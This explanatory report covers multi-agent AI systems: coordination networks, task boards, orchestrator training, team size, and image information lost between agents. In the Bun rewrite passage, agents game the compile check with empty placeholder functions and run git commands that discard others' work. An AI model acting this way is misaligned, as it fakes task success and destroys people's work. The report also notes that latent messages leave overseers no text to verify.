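Agents can also exchange messages directly with a few neighbours. If a hundred agents form a ten-by-ten grid with opposite edges joined, and each messages its four neighbours, the network carries 400 messages per round instead of the 9,900 of an all-to-all network. Each agent reads only 2,000 tokens. But information can take ten rounds to reach the farthest agent, and if each restatement has a 90 per cent chance of preserving a fact, the fact has only a 35 per cent chance of surviving any one ten-step route. Sparse networks suit tasks in which agents mostly need information from their neighbours, such as the running totals in SILO-BENCH.

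A shared file or task board can replace much of the conversation between agents, as long as they don't all need it at once. Cursor's first team of agents had no hierarchy. According to Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. An agent had to lock the file before changing it, so that two agents could not claim the same task. But agents held the lock for too long, failed to release it or changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did about as much work as two or three.

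Cursor then dropped the locks and rejected an agent's edit if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose small, safe tasks, and none took responsibility for the difficult ones.

Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a task board that worked better. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran 16 agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 without an orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by creating a small text file named after it. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the program that tracked changes to the code, forced the second to choose another. Each file therefore locked only one task instead of the whole list, which probably explains much of the difference from Cursor's experience, though the models and the number of agents also differed.

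The files could prevent two agents from claiming the same task, but agents could still claim differently named tasks that had the same cause. Carlini also assigned one agent to merge duplicate code, because the others often wrote functions that already existed.

### Letting the system choose the team

The right number of agents depends on the task. Anthropic's early research system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple question, so its developers added rules to the lead agent's instructions. Under these rules, finding a simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison may need two to four sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may need more than ten sub-agents. The lead agent still has to judge how difficult a question is before researching it.

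The orchestrator can also decide what kind of agents to create. *AOrchestra* (2026) defines each sub-agent by its instructions, context, tools and model. An orchestrator could thus give a regional researcher a cheap model and only the filings for its region. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, uses "agent swarm" for systems that create their agents in this way during the task and run several at once.

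Some developers train the orchestrator to make these decisions. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, did this for its model Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens those that earn a high reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) gives the reward as

*r*(performance) + λ₁*r*(parallel) + λ₂*r*(finish)

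The first term rewards success at the task. The second rewards running sub-agents in parallel, so that the orchestrator doesn't default to doing everything itself. The third rewards finished subtasks, so that the orchestrator gains little from starting agents with nothing useful to do. Moonshot AI gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ during training, leaving success as the main goal.

It also counted critical steps, which are the steps on the slowest path through the work. If an orchestrator takes one step and then starts three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 30 steps, the count is 31, rather than the total of 53. Dividing the 30-step job would lower the count, but splitting off more small jobs would not.

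Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* describes training only the orchestrator while the worker agents stay "frozen", like a football team in which only the coach is trained. Keeping the workers fixed makes it easier to tell whether the orchestrator's decisions improved or worsened the result. However, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists a later stage of joint training. It also notes that the full algorithm is not public, so other researchers can't easily reproduce the result.

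A small model can serve as the orchestrator. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, trained one to split work into parallel subtasks. They put agents and tools into one standard format so the orchestrator could call either in the same way. They first trained it on examples that included recovering from errors, then used reinforcement learning to balance success against efficiency and correct use of the format.

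### The mythical man-month

Frederick Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book on software projects, that adding people to a project can make it less productive. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) looked for the same effect among agents. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library system. They varied only the number of agents, keeping the same roles, instructions and model (Kimi K2 Turbo).

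Their measure of efficiency was the average number of tokens per agent:

tokens per agent = total tokens / number of agents

This average fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. The minimum was at six agents for a cinema booking system and close to eight for the other seven applications. Wu and colleagues describe three phases: first the agents gain from working in parallel, then these gains and the coordination overhead balance, and finally the overhead outweighs the gains.

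The lowest point is not necessarily the best team size, because the total number of tokens kept rising throughout. A simple model shows how both can happen. Suppose a project has a fixed cost *F*, each agent adds a cost *a*, and the cost of coordination grows with the square of the number of agents *n*. Then

total = *F* + *an* + *bn*²

tokens per agent = *F*/*n* + *a* + *bn*

The average is lowest when *n* = √(*F*/*b*). With made-up values of *F* = 6,400, *a* = 500 and *b* = 100, that is eight agents.

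| Agents | Total tokens | Tokens per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 8 | 16,800 | 2,100 |
| 32 | 124,800 | 3,900 |

Eight agents are the most efficient team by this measure, but they cost 2.4 times as much as one agent for the same application. Much of the early fall in the average comes from dividing the fixed cost among more agents. A larger team can still be worthwhile if it works faster or produces better software, but Wu and colleagues did not report speed or quality by team size. Their results show that larger teams cost more, but don't establish that eight is the best number.

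The Surgical Team Model (STM), named after Brooks's proposal to organise programmers like a surgical team, is designed to limit coordination between agents. A coordinator divides the project among specialists, such as an architect, a programmer and a tester. It decides which tasks must wait for others, forwards the results they need and combines the finished parts. Specialists contact each other directly only when their tasks depend on each other. If each specialist has a fixed number of links, the total number of links grows in proportion to team size, more slowly than if every agent were linked to every other.

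Wu and colleagues compared STM with MetaGPT and, separately, with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on five web applications, so STM has two sets of results. All the systems used the same older model, moonshot-v1-8k.

| Average per application | MetaGPT | STM, compared with MetaGPT | Claude Code | STM, compared with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions completed | 51% | 84% | 82.0% | 85.7% |
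| Tokens | 1,896 | 7,637 | 7,280 | 7,437 |
| Seconds | 24 | 136 | 160 | 215 |

STM did much better than MetaGPT but used four times as many tokens, so its larger budget could explain part of the gain. Compared with Claude Code, STM was ahead on three applications, level on one and 0.3 points behind on the other, which is close to a tie with only five applications. Most of STM's extra time was spent on one application.

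One entry in the token results also looks wrong. Both systems are listed as using 1,174 tokens on the inventory application, which would be little more than one token per line of working code. The two totals would probably still be similar if it were corrected. The larger limitation is that Wu and colleagues did not test STM with growing teams, so they haven't yet shown that its linear number of links makes it scale better.

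### What developers report

Developers have run much larger systems than most researchers. The table lists their own figures.

| System | Agents at once | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research assistant, 2025 | A lead agent and usually 3 to 5 sub-agents | About 15 times the tokens of a chat |
| Carlini's C compiler, 2026 | 16 | Just under $20,000 |
| Rewrite of the software Bun, 2026 | About 64 | About $165,000 |
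| Cursor's web browser, 2026 | About 2,000 at the peak | Part of a programme that used trillions of tokens |

The peak for the browser comes from *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, an interview with Lin that Willison (2026) published. Each large machine ran about 300 agents.

The research assistant is the only one of the four with a measured gain over a single agent. A team led by Claude Opus 4, with Sonnet 4 as sub-agents, scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. For example, the team could name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed. But judging by Anthropic's typical figures, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On a public test of web research, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. The gain may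 therefore come mostly from using more tokens, which separate contexts make practical.

Moonshot AI reports in *Agent Swarm* that its system, with up to 300 sub-agents, is about 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. This is plausible, though far from proportional to the number of agents. If 22 per cent of a job has to happen in sequence, such as planning it and combining the results, even an unlimited number of agents can't finish it more than about 4.5 times as fast.

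In July 2026, Cursor compared an old and a new version of its agent swarm by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*). Both versions used the same models and had the same time. After four hours, the new swarm passed between 73 and 85 per cent of a test suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed between 11 and 77 per cent. All four configurations of the new swarm later passed the full suite.

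With Grok 4.5, the old swarm made 68,000 changes to the code in two hours, about 70 times the new one's pace. Most of this work seems to have been wasted. The old swarm had more than 70,000 merge conflicts, in which agents had changed the same code in incompatible ways, while the new one had fewer than a thousand. In one file, 1,173 agents caused 7,771 conflicts. The old swarm also built three separate packages for the database's query language, because planners had no information about each other's designs.

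The new version added shared documents for design decisions, a neutral agent to resolve conflicts and an agent to split up files that grew too large. It also gave every agent a short guide written by earlier agents. The scores are good evidence that organisation matters, but Cursor changed too much at once to show which measure helped most. They also compare one swarm with another, without a single agent as a baseline.

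The choice of workers had a large effect on cost. GPT-5.5 in both roles cost $10,565, while Opus 4.8 as planner with the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339. Price per token was only part of the reason, because the first run also used 14.7 billion tokens and the second 2.6 billion. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* nevertheless attributes the gap between the workers' bills almost entirely to price per token.

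These accounts come from companies that sell the models or tools involved, and none is a controlled test of team size. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), crediting Ao and colleagues, also point out that if a team has more tools, more context or longer transcripts than the single agent it is compared with, nobody can tell whether better coordination or more information produced the gain.

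One experiment compared five ways of coordinating agents on 100 forecasting questions, using one model, the same tools and no web search. No difference between any two designs remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Total computation also varied between the designs. A hundred questions were evidently too few to distinguish the designs, and the experiment did not involve large teams. The Agensh experiments, which compared teams of up to 1,024 agents given equal time, are more informative about team size.

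### Tests in place of conversation

The large programming projects relied on automatic checks for much of their coordination. Carlini's compiler had to pass hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could pick a failing test and work on it alone. The agent could see from the test result whether it had succeeded, without a message from anyone.

This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. Because that was one huge test, all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was in the files compiled with the agents' compiler. This let agents look for different bugs in different files. Messages between agents would not have located the faults,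 because no agent had the information that GCC supplied.

The finished compiler could build Linux, but Carlini reports that it relied on GCC for one early stage of starting it on some machines, and that its own assembler and linker were still faulty. Towards the end of the project, new features often broke old ones.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a similar use of checks. Agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. When the Rust compiler produced about 16,000 errors, a program sorted them by package and divided them among 64 agents. For each agent that fixed errors, two others reviewed the change in separate contexts and another applied their corrections. Later, the agents' tasks were the failing tests from Bun's existing test suite.

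Agents sharing a copy of the code still interfered with each other. Some ran git commands that hid or discarded the others' work, so Sumner banned those commands. When told to make the code compile, agents replaced faulty functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing, so Sumner had to add a rule for the reviewers to reject such workarounds.

Anthropic, which owns Bun, reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that 19 faults appeared after the new version had passed every test. The team has since fixed them. The guide also recommends first running a test suite on deliberately broken code to confirm that the tests fail. The agents used most of their computation to reread earlier material. They processed 72 billion input tokens stored from earlier steps, in addition to 5.9 billion new ones (Willison, 2026).

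A project without a suitable test suite can sometimes use the original program as a reference. In another migration in Anthropic's guide, hundreds of agents translated a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript, and a script ran seven realistic scenarios on both versions and compared the outputs. The developer, Mike Krieger, ran the whole translation three times and used the first two results only to improve the instructions.

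The SQLite experiment is a partial exception, because Cursor hid the test suite from the agents and used it only for scoring. The agents had to rely on the manual, their reviewers and the Rust compiler. When an agent changed a central part of the code, everything that depended on the old design stopped compiling, and the agents responsible for those parts found a comment explaining the change. The compile errors therefore alerted only the agents that needed to know. This worked without a supplied test suite, but the manual specified the database's behaviour in unusual detail.

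Outside programming, large teams work best on wide searches with many separate parts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the example of finding the top three creators in each of 100 specialised areas of YouTube, with one sub-agent per area. Anthropic recommends teams for research in several independent directions. In 2025 it considered most coding tasks a poor fit because their parts depended on each other. The later coding projects succeeded where developers had found a way to separate the parts and check them.

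Research has no automatic check comparable to a compiler. Human testers discovered that Anthropic's early agents chose websites designed to rank highly in search results over academic papers. In the pump company's report, a program can compare revenue figures with the filings, but it won't report an error when six regional researchers all leave out the company's debt.

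## What is lost when agents pass on in words what they saw or heard?

A program can check a revenue figure against the filings, but the pump company's chart of quarterly sales has no printed figures to check. The researcher agent has to estimate the sales from the picture, and the other agents receive only what it writes down.

A model that takes in images first divides each one into small squares called patches. Claude models use patches of 28 by 28 pixels, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*. An image of 1,092 by 1,092 pixels is 39 patches wide and 39 high, so it becomes 1,521 vision tokens. OpenAI uses patches of 32 by 32 pixels for its recent models and counts an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels as 1,229 tokens. In a typical design, one part of the model turns each patch into a list of numbers, and another converts these lists into the form that the language model uses for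 words. The model then processes vision and text tokens together.

A model with access to an image works out a statement such as "sales fell in the third quarter" when a question makes it relevant, by drawing on some patches more than others. No vision token contains the statement itself. If the next question is about the fourth quarter, the model can draw on different patches. An agent that has only a written description can't do this, because the writer chose a few facts before anyone knew which would matter.

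### A description written before the questions

*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much information image descriptions lose. In the study, 24 models described 657 images, including photographs, financial reports, shopping pages and scenes for robots, without seeing the questions that would be asked about them. The text model Qwen2.5-72B then used only the descriptions to answer 33,027 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image.

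GPT-5 answered close to 98 per cent of the questions correctly when it had the images, but its accuracy was about nine percentage points lower when it had only its own descriptions of them. Accuracy fell by 9 to 16 points for the strong closed models and by 11 to 32 points for the open ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell less on documents (6.7 points) than on robot scenes (13.8 points).

These figures probably overstate the loss somewhat. GPT-5 helped select the questions, which favoured the ones it could answer from the image. The model that answered from the descriptions was also weaker. Still, the descriptions left out details that the models could find in the images.

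Longer descriptions scored higher, up to a point. Raising the average length from 21 words to 317 increased scores by 33.8 points, but raising it further to 471 added only 0.35. Giving the models a list of aspects to cover usually made the descriptions less useful. GPT-5's score on documents was 72.4 per cent with the list and 90.0 per cent with a simple request for a long description. The models tended to mention each aspect without describing it properly, as if filling in a form. A designer who gives the researcher a form for describing charts should therefore test whether it preserves more information than free text does.

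*Read Before You Use* (2026) found a similar loss in agents' memories. It started with 245 stored entries that held enough information to answer a question, then replaced their images with captions. Only 60.8 per cent of the entries were still sufficient with captions by GPT-4o-mini, and 67.3 per cent with captions by Qwen3-VL-4B. In one case, the captions described a whiteboard with dates on it but left out that some dates were crossed out, and an agent reading such a caption has no sign that anything is missing.

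### One misread value, three agents

The researcher can also misread the image. Suppose the pump company's chart has a solid line for 2025 and a dashed line for 2024. Quarterly sales in 2025 were €62 million, €65 million, €48 million and €65 million. For the third quarter, the researcher follows the dashed line by mistake and reads €58 million instead of €48 million. OpenAI warns developers that its models may struggle with charts in which colours or line styles vary.

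| Agent | What it has | What it passes on | What the chart supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The chart | Third-quarter sales were €58 million | €48 million |
| Analyst | The researcher's figures | Sales fell by 11 per cent from the second quarter | A fall of 26 per cent |
| Writer | The analyst's result | Demand dips slightly in the summer | Sales fell by about a quarter |

The analyst could notice that the four quarters add up to €250 million, although the annual revenue was €240 million, but it would need the chart to find out which quarter is wrong. If the researcher had written only "steady growth", the analyst could not have checked the total.

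### Why designers still send captions

Captions use far fewer tokens than images. If an image takes 1,500 tokens and six agents need it in their contexts for five rounds, they process 1,500 × 6 × 5 = 45,000 image tokens. A caption of 150 tokens takes 4,500, plus about 1,650 for one agent to read the image and write the caption. The image and caption sizes are assumptions, although 1,500 tokens is close to Anthropic's figure for an image of 1,092 by 1,092 pixels.

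Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so the 45,000 tokens cost 18 cents and the saving hardly matters for one chart. Sending the agents all two hundred pages of the annual report as images would use 9 million tokens, or $36. The pages would also take up 300,000 tokens in each agent's context.

However, the 150-token caption may be too short. It holds about 110 words, while the descriptions that preserved most of the useful detail in Yang and colleagues' test averaged 317 words, or roughly 420 tokens. At that length, the six agents would read about 12,700 tokens over five rounds, still less than a third of the tokens the image would require.

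Designers can also compress an agent's history without turning all of it into words. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) tested a single agent whose compressed memory kept images and close-up views. On a web search benchmark, this agent reached 31.7 per cent accuracy with less than half as many tokens as an agent with its full history, which reached 27.3 per cent.

### Later agents may have the image and still follow the text

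*Visual Multi-Agent System* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that attaching the misread chart to every message is enough, even though the writer could then check the researcher's figure.

Attention determines how much a model draws on each token in its context. Each layer assigns the tokens weights that add up to 1. The main attention measurements used LLaVA-NeXT-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. The agents took turns, and later agents received the image as well as the earlier agents' text.

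Average attention to the vision tokens fell from 0.165 in the first turn to 0.099 in the tenth and 0.063 in the twentieth, a drop of 62 per cent. It fell by 60 per cent in the middle layers, but by 21 per cent in the first layers and 30 per cent in the last. Attention to the instructions, which included the earlier agents' descriptions, rose.

Part of this decline may occur simply because the text gets longer. The attention weights add up to 1, so adding text lowers the image's share even if the weight of each text token relative to each image token stays the same. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, tripling the text would be enough to lower the image's share from 0.165 to about 0.063. Whatever the cause, the image has less influence on the later agents' answers.

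Yu and colleagues then tested which vision tokens the model needs. They grouped the tokens by whether the attention they received rose from layer to layer, fell, stayed low, or climbed to a single peak and then dropped. They also chose a random group for comparison. They set the internal values of one group to zero in the shallow, middle or deep layers and repeated the test. With no tokens removed, accuracy was 85.2 per cent.

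| Tokens removed | A quarter of the group, shallow layers | A quarter of the group, middle layers | The whole group, middle layers | The whole group, deep layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 51.8% | 78.9% | 59.0% | 82.6% |
| Constantly low attention | 55.1% | 84.3% | 78.3% | 84.6% |
| Rising attention | 41.9% | 79.4% | 52.3% | 81.6% |
| Falling attention | 41.6% | 78.3% | 52.9% | 82.4% |
| Single peak | 42.1% | 52.9% | 25.3% | 81.8% |

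In the shallow layers, removing a quarter of any group made the answers much worse. In the deep layers, removing a whole group made little difference, presumably because the model had already extracted the relevant information from the image. In the middle layers, the tokens with a single peak mattered far more than the others. Yu and colleagues show examples in which these tokens lie on the objects the question is about. The single-peak tokens made up 1.22 per cent of the vision tokens in the first turn and 0.10 per cent in the twentieth.

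The contrast between the groups is more informative than the exact scores or the size of the drops. Guessing on yes-or-no questions should give about 50 per cent, so a score of 25.3 per cent suggests that the removal also disrupted the model's ability to give a usable answer.

Attention to the image fell most in the middle layers, where the model mainly combines the image with the text. So if the writer receives both the chart and a note that gives third-quarter sales as €58 million, it may repeat that figure. The teams' results fit this explanation, as their performance began to decline at around five turns and was worse than a single agent's after 20. A designer could have a checker read the chart before it receives the researcher's note, although Yu and colleagues did not test this.

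### Relaying the vision tokens

Yu and colleagues' remedy, ViF, sends some vision tokens from one agent to the next along with the text. It selects the tokens with a single attention peak, combines them with the instructions in a small added network, and inserts the result between the next agent's own vision tokens and its text. ViF also changes the attention weights, moving attention in the middle layers from the instructions and the least active vision tokens to the other vision tokens, and in the deep layers from the vision tokens to the instructions.

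With six models of about seven billion parameters, ViF raised average scores on eight image benchmarks by 2.4 to 3.8 per cent, depending on the model and the topology. With models of 13 to 34 billion parameters, the gains were 3.6 to 4.4 per cent. Yu and colleagues also had GPT-5 rate the severity of hallucinations, and gave more weight to those later in the exchange. ViF lowered this severity score by more than 30 per cent. It increased computation by about 5 to 12 per cent.

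Five methods designed to reduce hallucination in single models lowered these teams' benchmark scores by an average of 0.5 to 2.6 per cent. Improving each agent's visual perception evidently doesn't solve the problem if the agents still rely on each other's descriptions.

Some of ViF's gain could come from its training, which also adjusts the language model, but the relayed tokens seem to matter too. In one team, ViF raised accuracy on the yes-or-no questions from 91.0 to 93.3 per cent, and removing three-quarters of the relayed tokens lowered it to 91.7.

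It is unclear whether these results carry over to the leading models of late 2026. The tests used open models from the LLaVA and Qwen families, with at most 34 billion parameters. The gains did not shrink with size within that range, but current models differ in training as well as size. ViF also needs access to a model's internal values, so customers who use a closed model through its developer's service can't install it. They could still test for the underlying problem by asking the same question about an image several times, adding more text from other agents to the context each time.

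### Sending a piece of the original

Agents based on closed models can send each other part of the image instead. In *AIM* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026), agents debated questions about images, audio and video, mainly using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They exchanged text, relevant pieces of the original (a region of an image, a segment of audio or a clip from a video), or both. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets.

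| Input | Text only | Pieces only | Text and pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 68.9% (6,615) | 71.2% (6,455) | 77.6% (6,060) |
| Audio | 47.6% (3,772) | 48.7% (4,137) | 50.9% (3,967) |
| Video | 72.4% (39,814) | 75.2% (100,871) | 76.4% (90,193) |

Each agent in these debates also processes the original input, so the pieces mostly direct it to the relevant part. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that an agent can have the image without using it. Sending only the coordinates of an image region saved tokens but substantially lowered accuracy.

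On image questions, exchanging text and pieces of the images used fewer tokens than exchanging text alone. Fan and colleagues explain that image regions can replace long descriptions and that the agents need fewer rounds. The score for how well the evidence supports an answer's claims also rose, from 0.61 with text alone to 0.71 with both. On video questions, exchanging both used more than twice as many tokens as text alone, for a gain of four points. AIM itself uses a small trained program to choose what the agents exchange for each question, including a graph of the objects and their relations. It reached 78.8 per cent on the same video questions with about 48,600 tokens.

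There is little comparable evidence on audio. Fan and colleagues used only two sets of audio questions, and their best method answered 51.8 per cent of one set and 46.8 per cent of the other correctly. At such low accuracy, the way agents exchange evidence may matter less than how well the model understands the sound. The questions also don't test what a transcript omits from a conversation, such as a chief executive's long pause before answering a question about a lawsuit.

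The evidence on video is somewhat better. Besides Fan and colleagues' results, Yu and colleagues tested ViF on two video benchmarks, where it raised LLaVA-NeXT-7B's scores from 49.2 to 52.0 per cent and from 60.4 to 61.9 per cent. Neither study measured whether attention to audio or video declines over successive turns the way attention to images did.

### Passing internal states instead of words

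A more general remedy is latent communication, in which agents send each other internal numerical states instead of written messages. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) compares 18 such methods, most of which send one of three kinds of state. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the model. A hidden state is that list after one or more layers have processed it. A key-value (KV) cache is the model's working memory of everything it has read.

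To build this cache, each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, called the key and the value. The model uses the key to determine how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the information that later tokens receive from it. The model stores both so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole context for each new token. LatentMAS, a system that several of the 2026 studies examine, puts the sender's cache in front of the receiver's at every layer. The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's context itself. According to *Agent Primitives* (2026), this works when both agents have the same parameters and encode token positions in the same way.

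If the researcher's context contains the sales chart, its cache includes entries for the chart's vision tokens. The analyst could then use those entries when it needs a value from the chart, instead of relying on what the researcher wrote. In *LAVE* (2026), a related system for video, one model examines selected frames and passes visual states, along with its written observations, to the agent that plans the next step.

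An internal state can also preserve uncertainty. The researcher's model gave "240" and "420" almost equal probability, but the note contained only one of them. CIPHER, a method from 2023, would instead send an average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by their probabilities.

Liu argues that internal states have much more capacity than words. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 32-bit numbers takes up 131,072 bits. But a written message has many tokens, and much of a hidden state may be useless to the receiver.

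The reported results are promising, especially for speed. LatentMAS improved on text by an average of 2.8 per cent across nine benchmarks. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) trained a small adapter that translates one model's cache for another. When the two models had different contexts, exactly correct answers rose by 23 per cent, and communication was 8.5 times as fast as with text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026), a similar approach beat text in 33 of 36 model-task combinations when the receiver lacked the sender's context. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) needs no trained adapter and produced the receiver's first token up to 12.2 times as fast.

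A controlled study by Wenzel, cited in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), found that latent messages matched text but never did better. A higher score with latent messages also doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender had worked out, because the extra numbers in the message might help in some other way.

In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) gave the receiver a cache from a different question. With the Qwen3 models, this swap changed accuracy by less than 2.8 points on standard tests of mathematics, science and medicine, where the receiver could solve the problems alone. On the medical questions, a cache filled with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but a cache from another question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seemed to benefit from having a normal cache, whatever question it came from.

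The result was very different when only the sender had the necessary facts. The receiver had to answer four-option questions about invented pairs of names and code words that it had never been given. Qwen3-8B was correct every time with the right cache, but only about 24 per cent of the time when the cache held irrelevant facts. Zhang and Emu (2026) found both effects in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*. On one set of mathematics problems, a latent message raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 15 points, but a message from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points.

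These results suggest that latent communication is most useful when one agent has evidence that another lacks, as with the sales chart. But both audits used text, so they don't show how well a cache conveys an image. In Cheng and colleagues' test, writing the facts directly into the receiver's prompt gave nearly perfect results with every model, while the cache gave only about 85 per cent with Mistral-Nemo-12B. Text works well when the sender knows which facts the receiver needs, which is hard to know when the evidence is a picture.

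Latent communication also requires access to the models' internals. Developers can build it with open-weight models or their own, but not through services that accept and return only ordinary inputs and outputs. Agents based on different models usually need a trained adapter, and some adapters convey little. Cheng and colleagues tested the released version of one such system, Cache-to-Cache, and detected no transfer of the sender's specific facts.

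People can't read the messages either. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) explains that LatentMAS generates some of its reasoning as steps that don't correspond to any token and exist only as lists of numbers, so a verification gate has no text to search for a wrong revenue figure. *KVMARK* (2026) proposes a watermark to reveal whether someone has altered a cache on its way between agents. It could confirm that the researcher's cache arrived intact, but not that the researcher read the right line on the chart.

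An error can still spread through a latent message. When Cheng and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B the cache from another question, about 64 per cent of its answers matched the facts in the wrong cache. Liu recommends written messages wherever people need to check the work, and latent ones for intermediate steps between closely linked agents. But someone may later need to check an intermediate step too. If the analyst took the €58 million figure from the researcher's cache, someone checking the report could find it in the analyst's calculation but would have no written message showing where it came from.

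## Is multimodal support still missing in 2026?

Basic support for images is now largely in place. Many models accept them, and newer message standards can carry them. But many multi-agent systems still exchange only text between agents, and agents often misread or ignore the images they do receive.

When Guo and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that multimodal systems were lacking, they treated this as one broad gap. For the pump company's analyst to benefit from the sales chart, four separate things have to work:

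| What "support" can mean | In the pump company's system | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The model accepts the input | The analyst's model can take in an image | Widespread for images |
| The message format can carry it | The researcher's message has room for the chart | Available, though some agents use older versions |
| The system forwards it | The program copies the chart to the analyst | Often missing in research systems, unclear in products |
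| The receiving agent uses it correctly | The analyst reads €48 million off the chart | Unreliable, especially across several images |

### What models accept and messages can carry

Designers can now choose from many models that accept images. *MECoBench* tested 15 of them, from GPT-5.4 to open-weight models with eight billion parameters, on household tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash also processed audio and video in Fan and colleagues' debates.

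Multimodal support is narrower for output than for input. Some models can generate images and speech, but agents in the team benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 mostly talk and act by writing. A household agent in MECoBench writes the name of an action, such as "grab", and a short description of the object, which another step then matches to an object in the simulator. The agent can look at a room, but it can't sketch the room for another agent.

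Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for messages between agents from different developers. Under version 0.2.1 of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents can negotiate whether to exchange text, files or structured data. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* adds that audio and video are sent as references to files. In docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, a code library for version 1.0, a message is a list of parts, and each part holds text, the raw contents of a file, a link to a file, or structured data. The researcher could therefore send its half-page note and the chart in one message.

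The Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools rather than to each other, also lets a tool return an image. A2A is designed for agents that don't share their internal states, so it offers a standard way to send the chart but not the researcher's cache.

Agents don't all adopt a new protocol version at once. According to Emergence AI, which offers an agent platform, the A2A protocol reached version 1.0 in early 2026, but the company's own reference agents still use version 0.3.0. Each of these agents publishes an "agent card" that lists what it can accept, so a sender can check the card first and describe non-text content in words if the receiver takes only text.

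### Teams that share only words

A message format that supports images helps only if the program attaches them. MECoBench compares itself with nine earlier benchmarks for cooperation in games and simulated homes. Only two of the nine gave agents images, and none let agents send images to each other. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) describes a similar gap in debate systems, where agents normally exchange answers and written reasons without comparing the visual evidence behind them.

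Some researchers deliberately restrict agents to communicating in text, to test how well they can describe what they see. *COMMA* (Ossowski, Maqbool and colleagues, 2024) adapts a video game about defusing a bomb. Only one agent can see the puzzle, and only the other has the manual. There are ten kinds of puzzle, and agents get partial credit on those with several steps.

Averaged over the ten puzzles, two GPT-4o agents scored 41.6 per cent, two o4-mini agents 43.8 per cent, and random actions 18.8 per cent. People working with GPT-4o as the expert scored 66.2 per cent, but they were the researchers who had designed the test. The paper gives higher overall figures for o4-mini (54.0) and for the people (69.0), which don't match its scores for the individual puzzles, so the lead of o4-mini, the reasoning model, over GPT-4o may be very small.

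In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents. Each agent could take screenshots of its own view but could send only text to the other.

| Task | What each agent has | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Put four abstract symbols in order | One sees the right order, the other places the symbols | 34% |
| Reach a point on a map | One sees the map, the other moves without seeing it | 55% |
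| Fill in a grid of noughts and crosses | Both see the grid, but each can place only one kind of mark | 73% |
| Find the differences between two scenes | Each sees one version of the scene | 80% |

The pairs did worst when one agent had to describe shapes that have no common name, which is where words should be least adequate. But the tasks differ in other ways too, and a shared view did not guarantee success: in the grid task, both agents could see the grid and still failed in 27 per cent of conversations. Part of the problem was evidently how the agents worked together, because average success rose from 60.5 to 70.5 per cent when Hernandez and Wilson added instructions aimed at the most common mistakes.

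Neither benchmark's main results include a single agent with all the information, so they can't separate the effect of having to communicate from the difficulty of the puzzles. GPT-4o is also a 2024 model, and newer ones may do much better.

### What the exchange itself costs

*Communicating about Space* (Sikarwar, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) provides the missing comparison. Two agents see the same room from different places. One has a question, such as how many shelves the room contains, and can exchange up to ten rounds of text with the other before answering. The benchmark has 1,250 questions about 899 computer-generated rooms. To make sure the second view mattered, the researchers removed questions that a strong model could reliably answer from one view.

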